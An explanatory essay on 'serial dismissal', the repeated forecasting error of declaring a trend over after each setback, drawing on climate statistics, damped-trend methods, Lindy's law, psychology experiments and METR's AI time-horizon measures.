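# Why forecasters dismiss a trend after each setback, and whether it happens with AI

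## What the pattern is and how to recognise it

Serial dismissal is a repeated forecasting error. A quantity follows a steady trend until an observation falls short of it, and forecasters declare the trend over. The trend then resumes, but the same forecasters declare it over again at the next disappointing observation. Possible examples include the German press's coverage of Hitler before 1933, official projections of solar power, and claims since 2022 that artificial intelligence (AI) had stalled.

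The research literature has no settled name for the pattern, so "serial dismissal" is used here as a description. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a short essay on AI from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls people's repeated underestimation of the pace of AI progress "exponential blindness". *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a mock hall of fame for forecasters who expected growth or decline to level off too early. Both categories cover almost any forecast that underrates a trend, whatever the forecaster's reasons. Serial dismissal is narrower because it requires a setback and repeated dismissal.

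### Trend, noise and structural break

The forecasting primer *Time series patterns* defines a trend as a long-term increase or decrease in the data. It doesn't have to be a straight line, and it can change direction. Judging a forecast against a trend also requires a stated rate of change.

Real data scatter around any trend. Freie Universität Berlin's course page *Seasonal decomposition* describes a series as y = T + S + E, where T is the trend, S a seasonal pattern and E the remainder, or noise. For a quantity that grows by a percentage, multiplying the parts is often more natural, so that a bad year reduces the expected value by a percentage. A setback is an observation below what the trend implied. It can be caused by noise or by a structural break, which is a lasting change in the trend's rate.

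The invented figures below start from a quantity that doubles every year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Two setbacks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 30 | 60 | 85 | 250 |
| Structural break | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 23 |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 24 | 39 | 56 | 72 |

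In year 5 the "two setbacks" and "structural break" rows both stand at 11, where doubling implied 16, and the first five numbers give no way to tell the rows apart. A forecaster who decides that doubling has ended and predicts 13 for year 6 is exactly right if there was a break, but if there was only a setback, 13 is less than half the actual figure. Suppose it was a setback, and the same forecaster sees 85 in year 8, decides again that doubling has ended, and predicts 100 for year 9. The actual figure is 250, which completes the sequence.

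Steady doubling is exponential growth. The quantity rises by a constant percentage, so its logarithm follows a straight line, ln y = a + bt, and its doubling time is (ln 2)/b. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that begins almost exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling. Its usual form is y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−m))), where K is the ceiling and m is the inflection point, when yearly gains start to shrink. Its percentage growth rate is r(1 − y/K). When the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, this rate has fallen by only a tenth, and ordinary noise easily hides a change of that size. In the table, the sigmoid differs from steady doubling by one unit in year 4.

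Even a visible bend in the curve may not show that growth is about to end. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and confinement to Spain's coronavirus cases up to 29 March 2020, when growth was already slowing. The lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak in 26% of the outcomes compatible with the data, while in the other 74% exponential growth continued at a lower rate. Spain did reach its peak around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March. When the team repeated the exercise on artificial data without any noise, the possible paths still varied widely. Forecasters can just as easily make the opposite mistake and expect growth to continue when it won't. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* warns that models which assume exponential growth can greatly overestimate an epidemic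 if they leave out interventions and changes in behaviour.

A trend can also outlast the individual technologies behind it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stalled at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to build the next generation. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models such a succession by multiplying k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product at first grows roughly like e^(kx), but the coefficient of x falls by about one at each inflection point, and the curve flattens after the last. Growth at the old rate therefore depends on new technologies, which past data cannot guarantee.

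A forecast is what its author expects to happen, while a scenario is what would happen under certain assumptions, for instance that no government changes its policy. A scenario's author may think those assumptions unlikely, so a scenario that turns out too low is a forecasting error only if somebody presented or used it as the most likely outcome.

### Four conditions

A case counts as serial dismissal if it meets all of these conditions:

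1. Somebody defined the trend, including the quantity and its rate, before judging the forecasts.
2. Dated forecasts exist from the same people or the same body, at more than one setback.
3. The errors have the same sign: every forecast underrated the trend.
4. The forecasters gave the setback as their reason.

The definition has to come first, because otherwise either side can pick the measure that suits it. Moore's law is an example. Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in the 1970s the rate slowed to a doubling every two years. Cross, in *Double, double, toil and trouble*, points out that people also use the phrase as shorthand for computers always getting better. By that looser standard the record is mixed, because transistor counts kept rising but the clock speeds of the fastest chips stopped climbing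 in the mid-2000s. Someone who predicted in 2005 that chips would stop getting faster was right if they meant clock speed, but wrong if they meant transistor counts.

The pattern requires the same people or body to repeat the error. When thousands of people discuss a trend, some will wrongly declare it over at every pause, and their quotations, listed together, look like one repeated mistake. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research joked to Cross that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. But if each of them is wrong once and then falls silent or changes their mind, none has repeated an error. Quotations can also mislead when they come from later accounts. Open Philanthropy (2016) traced many early predictions about AI to their original sources, and found that later accounts commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known ones from 1956 to 1973.

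A single wrong forecast is not enough to show the pattern, because it doesn't show how the forecaster reacts to being wrong. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson admits that he failed to foresee the rise of generative AI, which produces text and images. He had thought human-level AI might take thousands of years, because he saw no trend that anyone could reliably project towards it. His forecast was far off, but it was not a reaction to a setback.

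The pattern requires errors of the same sign, so a forecaster who is too low after one setback and too high after the next is inaccurate but doesn't fit it. Even a run of low forecasts can be luck. If each error were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, four forecasts in a row would all be too low one time in 16. Forecasts for overlapping years are weaker evidence, because a single surprise can make them all too low. The same test also identifies forecasters who are repeatedly too optimistic. Marc Snir, a supercomputing expert whom Cross cites, observed that the chip industry's official roadmap, a series of dated forecasts from one body, had been over-optimistic for a decade.

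### Setbacks, ceilings and measures

The condition about reasons is the hardest to check, because "this trend is over" can express quite different judgements.

One pattern is overreaction to a setback. The forecaster expected growth, saw a poor result, and cut the forecast by more than the result justified. Comparing forecasts made just before and just after the setback provides the evidence for this. If the forecaster already expected the trend to end, the setback did not change their mind.

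Another is a standing assumption that growth will level off. Mark Bohr of Intel described its effect when he said that the end of Moore's law "is always 10 years away", as quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. A forecaster who assumes this predicts flattening after good years as well as bad ones. The forecaster may have good reasons, and any mistake is about when growth will level off. Cross notes, for example, that a transistor in Intel's Skylake chips was only about 100 atoms across, which leaves limited room to shrink.

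Critics can also accept every point on the curve and still doubt whether the measured quantity matters. Linley Gwennap, a chip analyst, told Cross that Moore's law was over "from an economic standpoint" while manufacturers were still shrinking transistors. He complained that costs were climbing much faster than revenue.

If the trend resumes, anyone who took the setback for the end was wrong. The resumption counts against an assumed ceiling only once the quantity rises past the level, or keeps rising after the date, at which the ceiling was supposed to hold. It doesn't affect doubts about the measure. One person can hold two of these views at once, or move from one to another after a failed prediction, which is a reason to read the original text and not only the headline.

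### How AI progress is measured

AI researchers track progress mainly with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI systems. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which cannot exceed 100. Scores therefore have to flatten as systems approach full marks, even if the systems keep improving at the same pace, so a flattening score is poor evidence that capabilities have stalled.

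METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, introduced a measure without such a cap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time skilled humans need, that an AI system completes half the time. In the later version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe, the suite has 228 software tasks. Engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success p on a task of human length t:

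log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

An AI system's horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes humans, regardless of how long it takes the AI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. METR originally found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

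A time horizon is a statistical estimate, and equal steps on its scale are not equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The measure also covers a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks were all software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. The task suite also changes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps separate results for versions 1.0 and 1.1, so forecasters have to specify which version they are using.

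In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities that are also getting harder to measure, and add longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but systems remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked the systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

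Capability scaling is the rise in what AI systems can do as computing power, data and methods improve. Computing power alone does not explain this rise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR also cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

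Two recent disputes over these measures look like serial dismissal but do not meet its conditions. In February 2026 Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's data on 15 leading systems and put the inflection point in June 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation considered the paper debunked the same day, when OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend. New results above a fitted sigmoid do count against that curve. But Ge and colleagues argued for a ceiling only once, and not in response to a setback. They also called the recent gains undeniable and wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own.

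Naam objects to the measure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening. Longer tasks completed inside those companies would answer his objection, but another doubling of the benchmark horizon would not.

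## How far a setback should change a forecast

After a bad year, a forecaster has to judge how likely it is that the trend has ended. That depends on how much the quantity usually varies, and on how likely an ending already seemed. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the setback = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the trend has ended, divided by its probability if the trend continues.

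### A bad year with more and less noise

Suppose the natural logarithm of a quantity rises by 0.5 a year on average, so the quantity grows by about 65%. The rise in any one year varies around this average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of other years. A forecaster starts with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that growth has stopped. The quantity then goes a year without growing.

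If growth has stopped, zero is the most likely result. If growth continues, zero is 1.67 standard deviations below the average. A result of zero is therefore e^(0.5²/(2 × 0.3²)), or about 4, times as likely if growth has stopped as if it continues. This raises the odds that growth has stopped from 1:9 to about 4:9. The probability rises from 10% to about 31%, so growth is still more likely than not to continue.

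With noise of 0.15, the same year of zero growth gives a ratio of about 259 to 1, and the chance that growth has stopped rises to about 97%. The quantity fell short by the same amount in both cases, but the evidence is weak in one and almost decisive in the other. The starting probability matters too:

| Chance of a stop before the bad year | After it, with noise of 0.3 | After it, with noise of 0.15 |
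|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 72% |
| 10% | 31% | 97% |
| 50% | 80% | 99.6% |

The growth forecast for next year is an average over the two possibilities. With a 10% chance of a stop, expected growth is 0.45 log units. After the bad year, it falls to about 0.35 in the noisy series and about 0.02 in the quieter one. A forecaster who predicts zero growth is roughly right about the quieter series but overreacts badly to the noisy one. Neither series in this example later makes up the growth it lost, so even a forecaster who is certain that growth continues has to lower the forecast level for every later year by about 39%.

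Another year of zero growth in the noisy series would raise the chance that the trend has stopped from 31% to 64%, while a normal year would bring it back to 10%. A forecaster who moves from 10% to 31% and back has made no mistake, even though the setback turned out to be noise.

These figures assume that the forecaster knows the size of the noise and that years are independent. If a temporary cause makes bad years cluster, several in a row are weaker evidence of a changed trend than the same number of independent bad years. The example also considers only a complete stop as the alternative to unchanged growth. Suppose instead that growth may have halved, and that the year brings exactly half the usual growth. With noise of 0.3, this result favours "halved" over "unchanged" by only 1.4 to 1, and four such years provide as much evidence for halving as one year of zero growth provides for a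 complete stop.

### Tests for a structural break

Statisticians look for a structural break by asking whether a bent line fits the data better than a straight one, by more than noise could explain. The bent line that Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, use for temperatures is typical:

- up to time c: y = α + βt
- after time c: y = α + βt + Δ(t − c)

Here β is the original slope and Δ is the change in slope at time c. The test assumes Δ is zero and rejects that assumption only if noise alone would rarely produce a bend as large as the one in the data.

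Testing for a bend in the trend is routine if the forecaster has an independent reason to suspect a particular date. Usually, though, the forecaster has searched the series for the date where the bend looks largest. Such a search always finds some bend, so the test has to meet a higher standard. Foster and Rahmstorf set their standard by generating artificial series with no bend, searching each one in the same way, and recording how large a bend noise alone could produce.

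Noise in a time series often carries over from one year to the next, which statisticians call autocorrelation. A few warm years in a row can then look like a new trend. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) showed this with the HadCRUT record of global temperature in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*. When they treated each year's noise as independent and let the trend line jump at each break, they found breaks around 2000 and 2012. Both disappeared once they allowed for autocorrelation.

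A test's power is its chance of detecting a break that is really there. Short series have little power because a slope from a few points is very uncertain. With n yearly observations and independent noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

σ × √(12/(n(n² − 1)))

Global temperature rose by about 0.17 °C per decade from the 1970s to 2000, and it scatters around its trend by about 0.1 °C. A slope estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of about 0.11 °C per decade, so it can easily be zero or twice the true rate even if warming never changes pace. With 20 years of data, the standard error falls by almost two thirds, to about 0.04 °C per decade.

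A change in trend is even harder to detect when its date also has to be found. In the HadCRUT data from 1970 to 2023, Beaulieu and colleagues found the largest apparent change in 2012, when the slope rose from 0.19 to 0.29 °C per decade. The later slope would have had to reach 0.39, about twice the earlier one, to be significant. They also calculated that for their test to detect an increase beginning in 2010, the increase would have to be 84% with data up to 2024, 58% with data up to 2030 and 39% with data up to 2040. An increase beginning in 2015 would have to be 133% to be detectable in 2024. Their test covers changes in either direction, so a recent slowdown is just as hard to confirm.

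### The claimed pause in global warming

In the years after 1998, many people claimed that global warming had slowed or stopped, and called this the "pause" or "hiatus". They usually dated it from 1998 or 2001. Both years were unusually warm for their time, and 1998 followed a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that temporarily raises global temperature. A trend line that starts at such a peak will be flatter than the long-term trend. *Change points of global temperature* (Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell, 2015) points out that the trend lines from these years still sloped upward.

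In the HadCRUT4 record, warming appeared to slow from 0.17 °C per decade in 1972–2000 to 0.03 °C in 2001–2014. NASA's record shows a smaller drop, to 0.07 °C. Part of the difference comes from large gaps in HadCRUT4's coverage of the Arctic, the fastest-warming region. Fyfe and colleagues claimed in 2016 that warming was significantly slower in 2001–2014 than before.

Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, replied that this ignored how people had chosen the period. A 14-year period picked at random would have had less than a 2% chance of showing so low a trend in HadCRUT4, but people picked this one because its trend was low. Rahmstorf and colleagues compared this with rolling two dice until both land on one, then presenting that roll as evidence that the dice are loaded. They simulated 10,000 series in which warming continued at a constant rate. At least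 one 14-year stretch had a trend as low as the observed one in 31% of the simulations for HadCRUT4 and 73% for NASA's record. For the slightly shorter period 2000–2012 in NASA's record, the figure was 96%, so such a stretch was to be expected even with constant warming.

They also objected to drawing separate lines before and after 2001, because the second line can start at a different height from where the first ends, which makes the slopes look more different than they are. In a test that allows for this jump, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 6% for HadCRUT4 and about 30% for the record from the US agency NOAA. When they required the lines to meet, the change of slope did not reach even 80% confidence in any of five records.

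Cahill and colleagues estimated from the data when the temperature trend changed. In four temperature records up to 2014, the best fit had bends at about 1912, 1940 and 1970, and none near 1998. Their method might have missed a real change because it lacked power, so they simulated a world in which warming stopped completely in 1998. The method detected the stop in 92 of 100 runs. The absence of a bend near 1998 is therefore good evidence against a complete stop, but much weaker evidence against a partial slowdown, which is harder to detect.

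*Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System* (2018) defends the claim that warming paused. Its tests point to a break in the early 1990s, which it considers consistent with a hiatus, though it acknowledges that the sample is small. It cites earlier work by Estrada and Perron, who attributed the slower warming to slower growth in the heating effect of greenhouse gases and argued that natural fluctuations had hidden the change, not caused it. A measured change in a cause is useful evidence because it can suggest a date for the break without a search through the temperatures. But the early 1990s are well before the supposed start of the pause. Rahmstorf and colleagues also cite an analysis of every 15-year trend between 1970 and 2014, which found that the most unusual was the fast warming of 1992–2006.

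Temperatures then rose sharply. In most records 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new high, so anyone who had taken the pause for the end of warming was wrong. The debate turned to whether warming had accelerated, which raised the same statistical problems. With data up to 2016, Rahmstorf and colleagues found no significant acceleration, but said later data might show that one had begun around 2014. A separate group, Beaulieu and colleagues, used data up to 2023 and still detected no change in the warming rate after the 1970s, even though 2023 was far hotter than their model predicted.

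Foster and Rahmstorf then reduced the noise by estimating how much of each year's temperature came from El Niño, volcanic eruptions and variations in the sun, and subtracting it. In the adjusted data they found a significant increase in the rate of warming, beginning in 2013 or 2014, in all five records. In the unadjusted data the increase still fell short of 95% confidence. As in the worked example, the same change was stronger evidence when there was less noise. If their date is right, their 2017 analysis came about three years after a real break, with too little data to confirm it. They acknowledge that the adjustment is imperfect and may not remove all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024. When they left out those two years, only two of the five records reached 95% confidence.

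The size of the acceleration is less certain. Foster and Rahmstorf's bent line puts current warming at 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade, depending on the record, while a smooth curve through the same data gives 0.25 to 0.29. In *The kinematics of global warming*, Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés (2026) compared four methods, which gave similar estimates of total warming since pre-industrial times, about 1.40 °C, but different estimates of the current rate. Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés prefer an estimate of 0.47 °C per decade. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, accepts that there is some evidence of acceleration but calls for better methods of predicting what comes next.

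### Damping a trend in advance

A forecaster can also allow for a break before any setback happens. An ordinary trend forecast for h years ahead is the current level plus h times the slope. The damped-trend method shrinks the growth of each successive year by a factor φ, between 0 and 1:

forecast for year h = level + slope × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

With a slope of 0.5 log units a year and φ = 0.8, the terms in brackets add up to 2.69 over five years, compared with 5 for an undamped trend. The damped forecast rises 1.34 log units, to 3.8 times the current quantity. The undamped forecast rises 2.5 log units, to 12.2 times the current quantity, which is about three times as high. At any horizon, the terms add up to less than φ/(1 − φ), which is 4 here, so the damped forecast never exceeds 7.4 times the current quantity.

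We can think of φ as the chance that growth continues each year. If growth has a 20% chance of stopping for good each year, the chance that it is still going after h years is 0.8^h, and the average outcome in log units equals the damped forecast. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, gives the average number of periods before a trend changes as φ/(1 − φ), which is four years when φ is 0.8 and nine when it is 0.9. Software estimates φ from past data, giving a value near 1 for a strong, smooth trend and a lower value for an erratic one. This estimation distinguishes the method from trend damping, people's tendency to flatten trends when they forecast by eye.

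Gardner and McKenzie published the damped trend method in 1985. Gardner was working for the Navy, where forecasts of demand for spare parts ran too high and left excess stock. When he tested the method on a real inventory system, it reduced the money tied up in stock by 7%, or $30 million, compared with a method that assumed no trend. An undamped trend consistently overestimated demand. Damping helps in such cases because trends in business data change often, and because part of any estimated slope is noise, which an undamped forecast multiplies by the number of years ahead.

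Armstrong (1986), in *Research on Forecasting*, reviewed 25 years of studies and found that sophisticated ways of extrapolating data had hardly improved accuracy. He named damping as an exception, citing Gardner and McKenzie. The M-competitions, in which researchers tried many forecasting methods on the same data, provided larger tests. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) compares the damped trend with Box-Jenkins, a more complex and widely used family of methods. The damped trend's average percentage error was 28% smaller in the M2 competition, which had 29 series, but only 3% smaller in M3, which had 3,003. M3 deserves more weight because it was larger, so the damped trend's advantage was probably small. Another simple method, Theta, beat the damped trend in M3.

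These are averages over many kinds of series, most of which don't have strong trends. When Gardner and McKenzie later fitted the method to the M3 data, it left the trend undamped in only about 12% of the series and damped it to almost nothing in roughly 40%. Gardner warns that the method's forecasts may be too low when a trend is strong. A forecaster who always damps such a trend can forecast too low year after year, with or without a setback.

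When recent data depart from a long trend, Armstrong and colleagues recommend moving the short-term trend towards the long-term one, which in practice means treating a setback largely as noise. Their table lists no comparisons that test this rule. Gardner objects that every lasting change begins as a short-term departure. For example, a product's sales change course sharply when its growth phase ends, and a forecaster who keeps returning to the long-term trend will then forecast too high.

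### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Fitting a sigmoid looks like a more precise way to allow for an ending, because the curve includes a ceiling. But early data contain almost no information about where that ceiling is. Far below the ceiling K, the sigmoid formula is almost the same as

y ≈ K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt)

Early data determine the growth rate r and the product K × e^(−rm), but not the ceiling K and the inflection point m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point (ln 2)/r years later gives almost the same early curve. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 in year 1 and at first doubles every year reaches 7.5 in year 4 if the ceiling is 100, and 7.9 if it is 1,000. Measurement errors of a few per cent can hide this tenfold difference in the ceiling.

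The more the growth has visibly slowed, the better the data can locate the ceiling of a true sigmoid. But growth that slows does not always have a nearby ceiling. Castro and colleagues explain why in their model of Spain's coronavirus epidemic. Before a lockdown, infections grow exponentially. The lockdown moves susceptible people into confinement at a rate q, while others leave it, or never properly observe it, at a rate p. Growth slows during the transition, whatever happens afterwards. The epidemic shrinks in the end only if

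R₀ × p/(p + q) < 1

where R₀ is the number of people each case would infect at the start. Otherwise the curve bends and then settles into a new, slower exponential.

With the typical values they estimated for Spain, infections double about every 1.7 days before the lockdown and about every 31 days once the transition is over. Growth slows enormously but doesn't stop. The outcome also depends heavily on p, which they estimated at 0.007 a day. If p were 0.003 and everything else stayed the same, the epidemic would peak and shrink, according to the formula. Data from the first weeks could not reliably distinguish such values, so their fit allowed both a peak and continued growth.

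More data did not always narrow the range. Even after the peak, when the fit looked much tighter, actual figures drifted from the most likely forecast within about two weeks, and estimates of when cases would fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months. Castro and colleagues add that standard sigmoids are worse in one respect, because their equations assume that any slowdown leads to a ceiling. Fitting one to an epidemic therefore rules out continued growth before the data are considered. A similar problem affects other fits to ongoing growth, including the one by Ge and colleagues to AI time horizons.

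Knowing how a process works can reveal limits that the curve alone does not show. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and an engineer may be able to calculate the maximum speed of a type of engine. These limits come from outside the fitted data, so the forecaster can check them separately.

### Lindy's law

When nobody understands the process well enough to do this, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recommends defaulting to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. His example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) is a sign that says when a geyser last erupted. With no other information, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if the sign says 100,000 years ago, and quite likely if it says ten minutes ago.

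He applies this to AI. Most people date the era of rapid scaling from 2019, which made the trend seven years old in 2026. Assuming a Pareto distribution, he puts the chance that it will end within two more years at 22%. A Pareto distribution is one in which long durations are rare but much less rare than in a bell curve. The chance that a trend of age T lasts at least another s years is

(T/(T + s))^a

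where the exponent a sets how quickly long durations become rare. With a = 1, the chance that a seven-year trend survives two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends is 2/9, or 22%.

The choice of 1 follows from treating the present as a random moment in the trend's life. A seven-year trend will end within two years only if at least seven ninths of its life has passed, and the probability that a random moment falls in the last two ninths is 2/9. The same assumption makes older trends less likely to end soon. A seven-year trend has a 12.5% chance of ending in the next year, and a 14-year trend has a 6.7% chance. The damped-trend method instead assumes the same chance every year, and a forecaster who thinks that growth is overdue to end assumes that the chance rises.

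Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but in his geyser example he calls this kind of estimate a median. If the Pareto distribution has an exponent of 1, seven years is the median, so the trend has an even chance of lasting at least that much longer. The mean is infinite because a few extremely long-lived trends dominate it. A mean of seven years would require an exponent of 2, which would lower the median to 2.9 years and raise the chance of the trend ending within two years from 22% to 40%. Alexander says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

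The start date matters as much. Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary choice and mentions 2017 as another. With an exponent of 1, counting from 2017 lowers the chance of the trend ending within two years to 18%. If a new, faster trend began in 2024, it has only two years of history, and the chance is 50%. All three dates are defensible, and Lindy's law doesn't help to choose between them.

The argument also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life, but the question of whether a trend is ending usually comes up when growth has become spectacular or has just faltered. Lindy's law considers only a trend's age, not its setbacks, so it can at most provide the starting probability for Bayes' rule. For a seven-year-old trend, the probability of ending in the coming year is 12.5%. If there is then no growth that year, in a series as noisy as the first one above, the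 probability that the trend has ended rises to about 36%.

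## How people extend trends and take in good news

Psychologists have studied how people extend lines on graphs, estimate the size of epidemics and judge risks after a lucky escape. Some of the errors they found make forecasts too low even when a trend has never faltered. Others follow a disappointing result or a disaster that didn't happen, so they are closer to dismissing a trend after each setback.

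### Trend damping

Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 MBA students 18 time series that differed in trend, randomness and graphical presentation. The students estimated a future value and a range that would probably contain it, and the researchers compared these answers with those of a simple regression. In a pattern called trend damping, the forecasts lay below rising trend lines and above falling ones, as if the students expected every trend to fade.

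The students' ranges also depended too little on how noisy the series was. After a setback, this may matter more than damping, because a forecaster who underestimates the noise will take an ordinary bad year as strong evidence that the trend has ended. In the earlier worked example, a forecaster who assumed half the true noise would be almost certain that growth had stopped, when it was still more likely than not to continue. Lawrence and Makridakis did not test whether underestimating noise leads people to misread a bad year in this way.

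Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, compared three explanations for the flattening:

- Anchoring: people start from the last data point and adjust for the trend, but not by enough.
- Context: people pull each forecast towards the average of the trends they have seen in the experiment, so steep lines come out too flat.
- Adaptation: people have learnt from experience that growth usually slows, and they allow for it.

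In Harvey and Reimers's first experiment, online volunteers played an adviser forecasting a company's sales. They saw graphs of 50 points and clicked to predict the next eight. Some lines accelerated, some were straight and some were already levelling off. After Harvey and Reimers removed outliers, the remaining 662 people had damped most of the steeper lines. But when a line was clearly levelling off, they tended to forecast values above the true curve. People who always adjust too little from the last point cannot overshoot like this, so anchoring alone doesn't explain the results.

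People also gave higher forecasts for the same accelerating line when the other lines in their set were steeper. A second experiment, with 243 paid participants and only straight lines, produced similar results. People's forecasts were too flat for steep lines and too steep for the shallowest ones. Both context and adaptation could explain this.

To separate these explanations, Harvey and Reimers ran a third experiment in which each participant saw just one graph, so no average of other graphs could influence the forecast. The 965 participants who remained after outliers were removed still damped straight and accelerating lines, and still overshot a little when a line was levelling off, so context cannot be the whole explanation. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people carry an idea of normal growth from everyday life, and that recent examples can shift it. They cite a 1983 experiment by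 Keren in which people in Canada and Israel forecast food prices that were rising exponentially. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, damped the trend much less.

The case for adaptation comes largely from ruling out other explanations. Harvey and Reimers didn't measure how fast trends grow in people's everyday lives, so they couldn't check whether forecasts lean towards that rate. But they point out that the damped-trend method improves statistical forecasts of real data, so flattening a trend by eye may also be sensible. Flattening counted as an error in the experiments because the artificial trends always continued. Not everyone flattens straight lines, either. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people, who extended linear trends accurately and with little bias.

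The graphs that Harvey and Reimers used contained no setbacks beyond random scatter. The closest evidence comes from series without a trend. If values vary independently around an average of 100 and the latest is 80, the best forecast for the next one is still 100. In experiments that Harvey and Reimers cite, people chose a figure between the latest value and the average, as if one low value made another more likely. In real data it often does, which is probably why people expect it. If they treat a growing series the same way, a bad final year will pull their forecasts down too far.

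Anchoring cannot explain all of trend damping, but the last data point may still influence forecasts. *Order effects in judgmental forecasting* (Theocharis and Harvey, 2015) describes forecasters as starting from the last point and basing each later forecast on the one before, so errors can accumulate as they look further ahead. In the paper's two experiments, people who forecast the most distant point first were more accurate, especially at longer horizons.

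### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity will rise when it grows by a constant percentage. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five yearly values of an index, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for the value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 if it kept growing at that rate. Ninety per cent of participants gave an answer less than half that size.

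Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise such answers with a simple model. If the quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extend it as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

Here α reflects a general willingness to give large numbers, and β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. For a perfect forecaster, both are 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw a list of numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If α is 1, someone with a β of 0.20 would predict that the index rises from 148 to only about 400 in five years, and someone with a β of 0.04 would predict about 180.

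Five numbers do not prove that growth is exponential, so people might reasonably have fitted a different curve. Jones suggested in 1977 that people were fitting a polynomial, a curve built from powers of time such as t² and t³. If they use the simplest polynomial that passes through every point, extra points should raise their forecasts. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this on 128 psychology students in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. The students saw the same growth shown with three values (3, 20 and 148, for example), five or seven. Forecasts from seven values were about a third as high as forecasts from three. Wagenaar and Timmers think that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the same growth is shown with more values.

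People do much better when a series is falling. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series that shrank by a constant percentage, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which should reach 3 after five more years. The typical β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of the students answered correctly. The task is easier because most of the fall is already in the data and the answer cannot be below zero.

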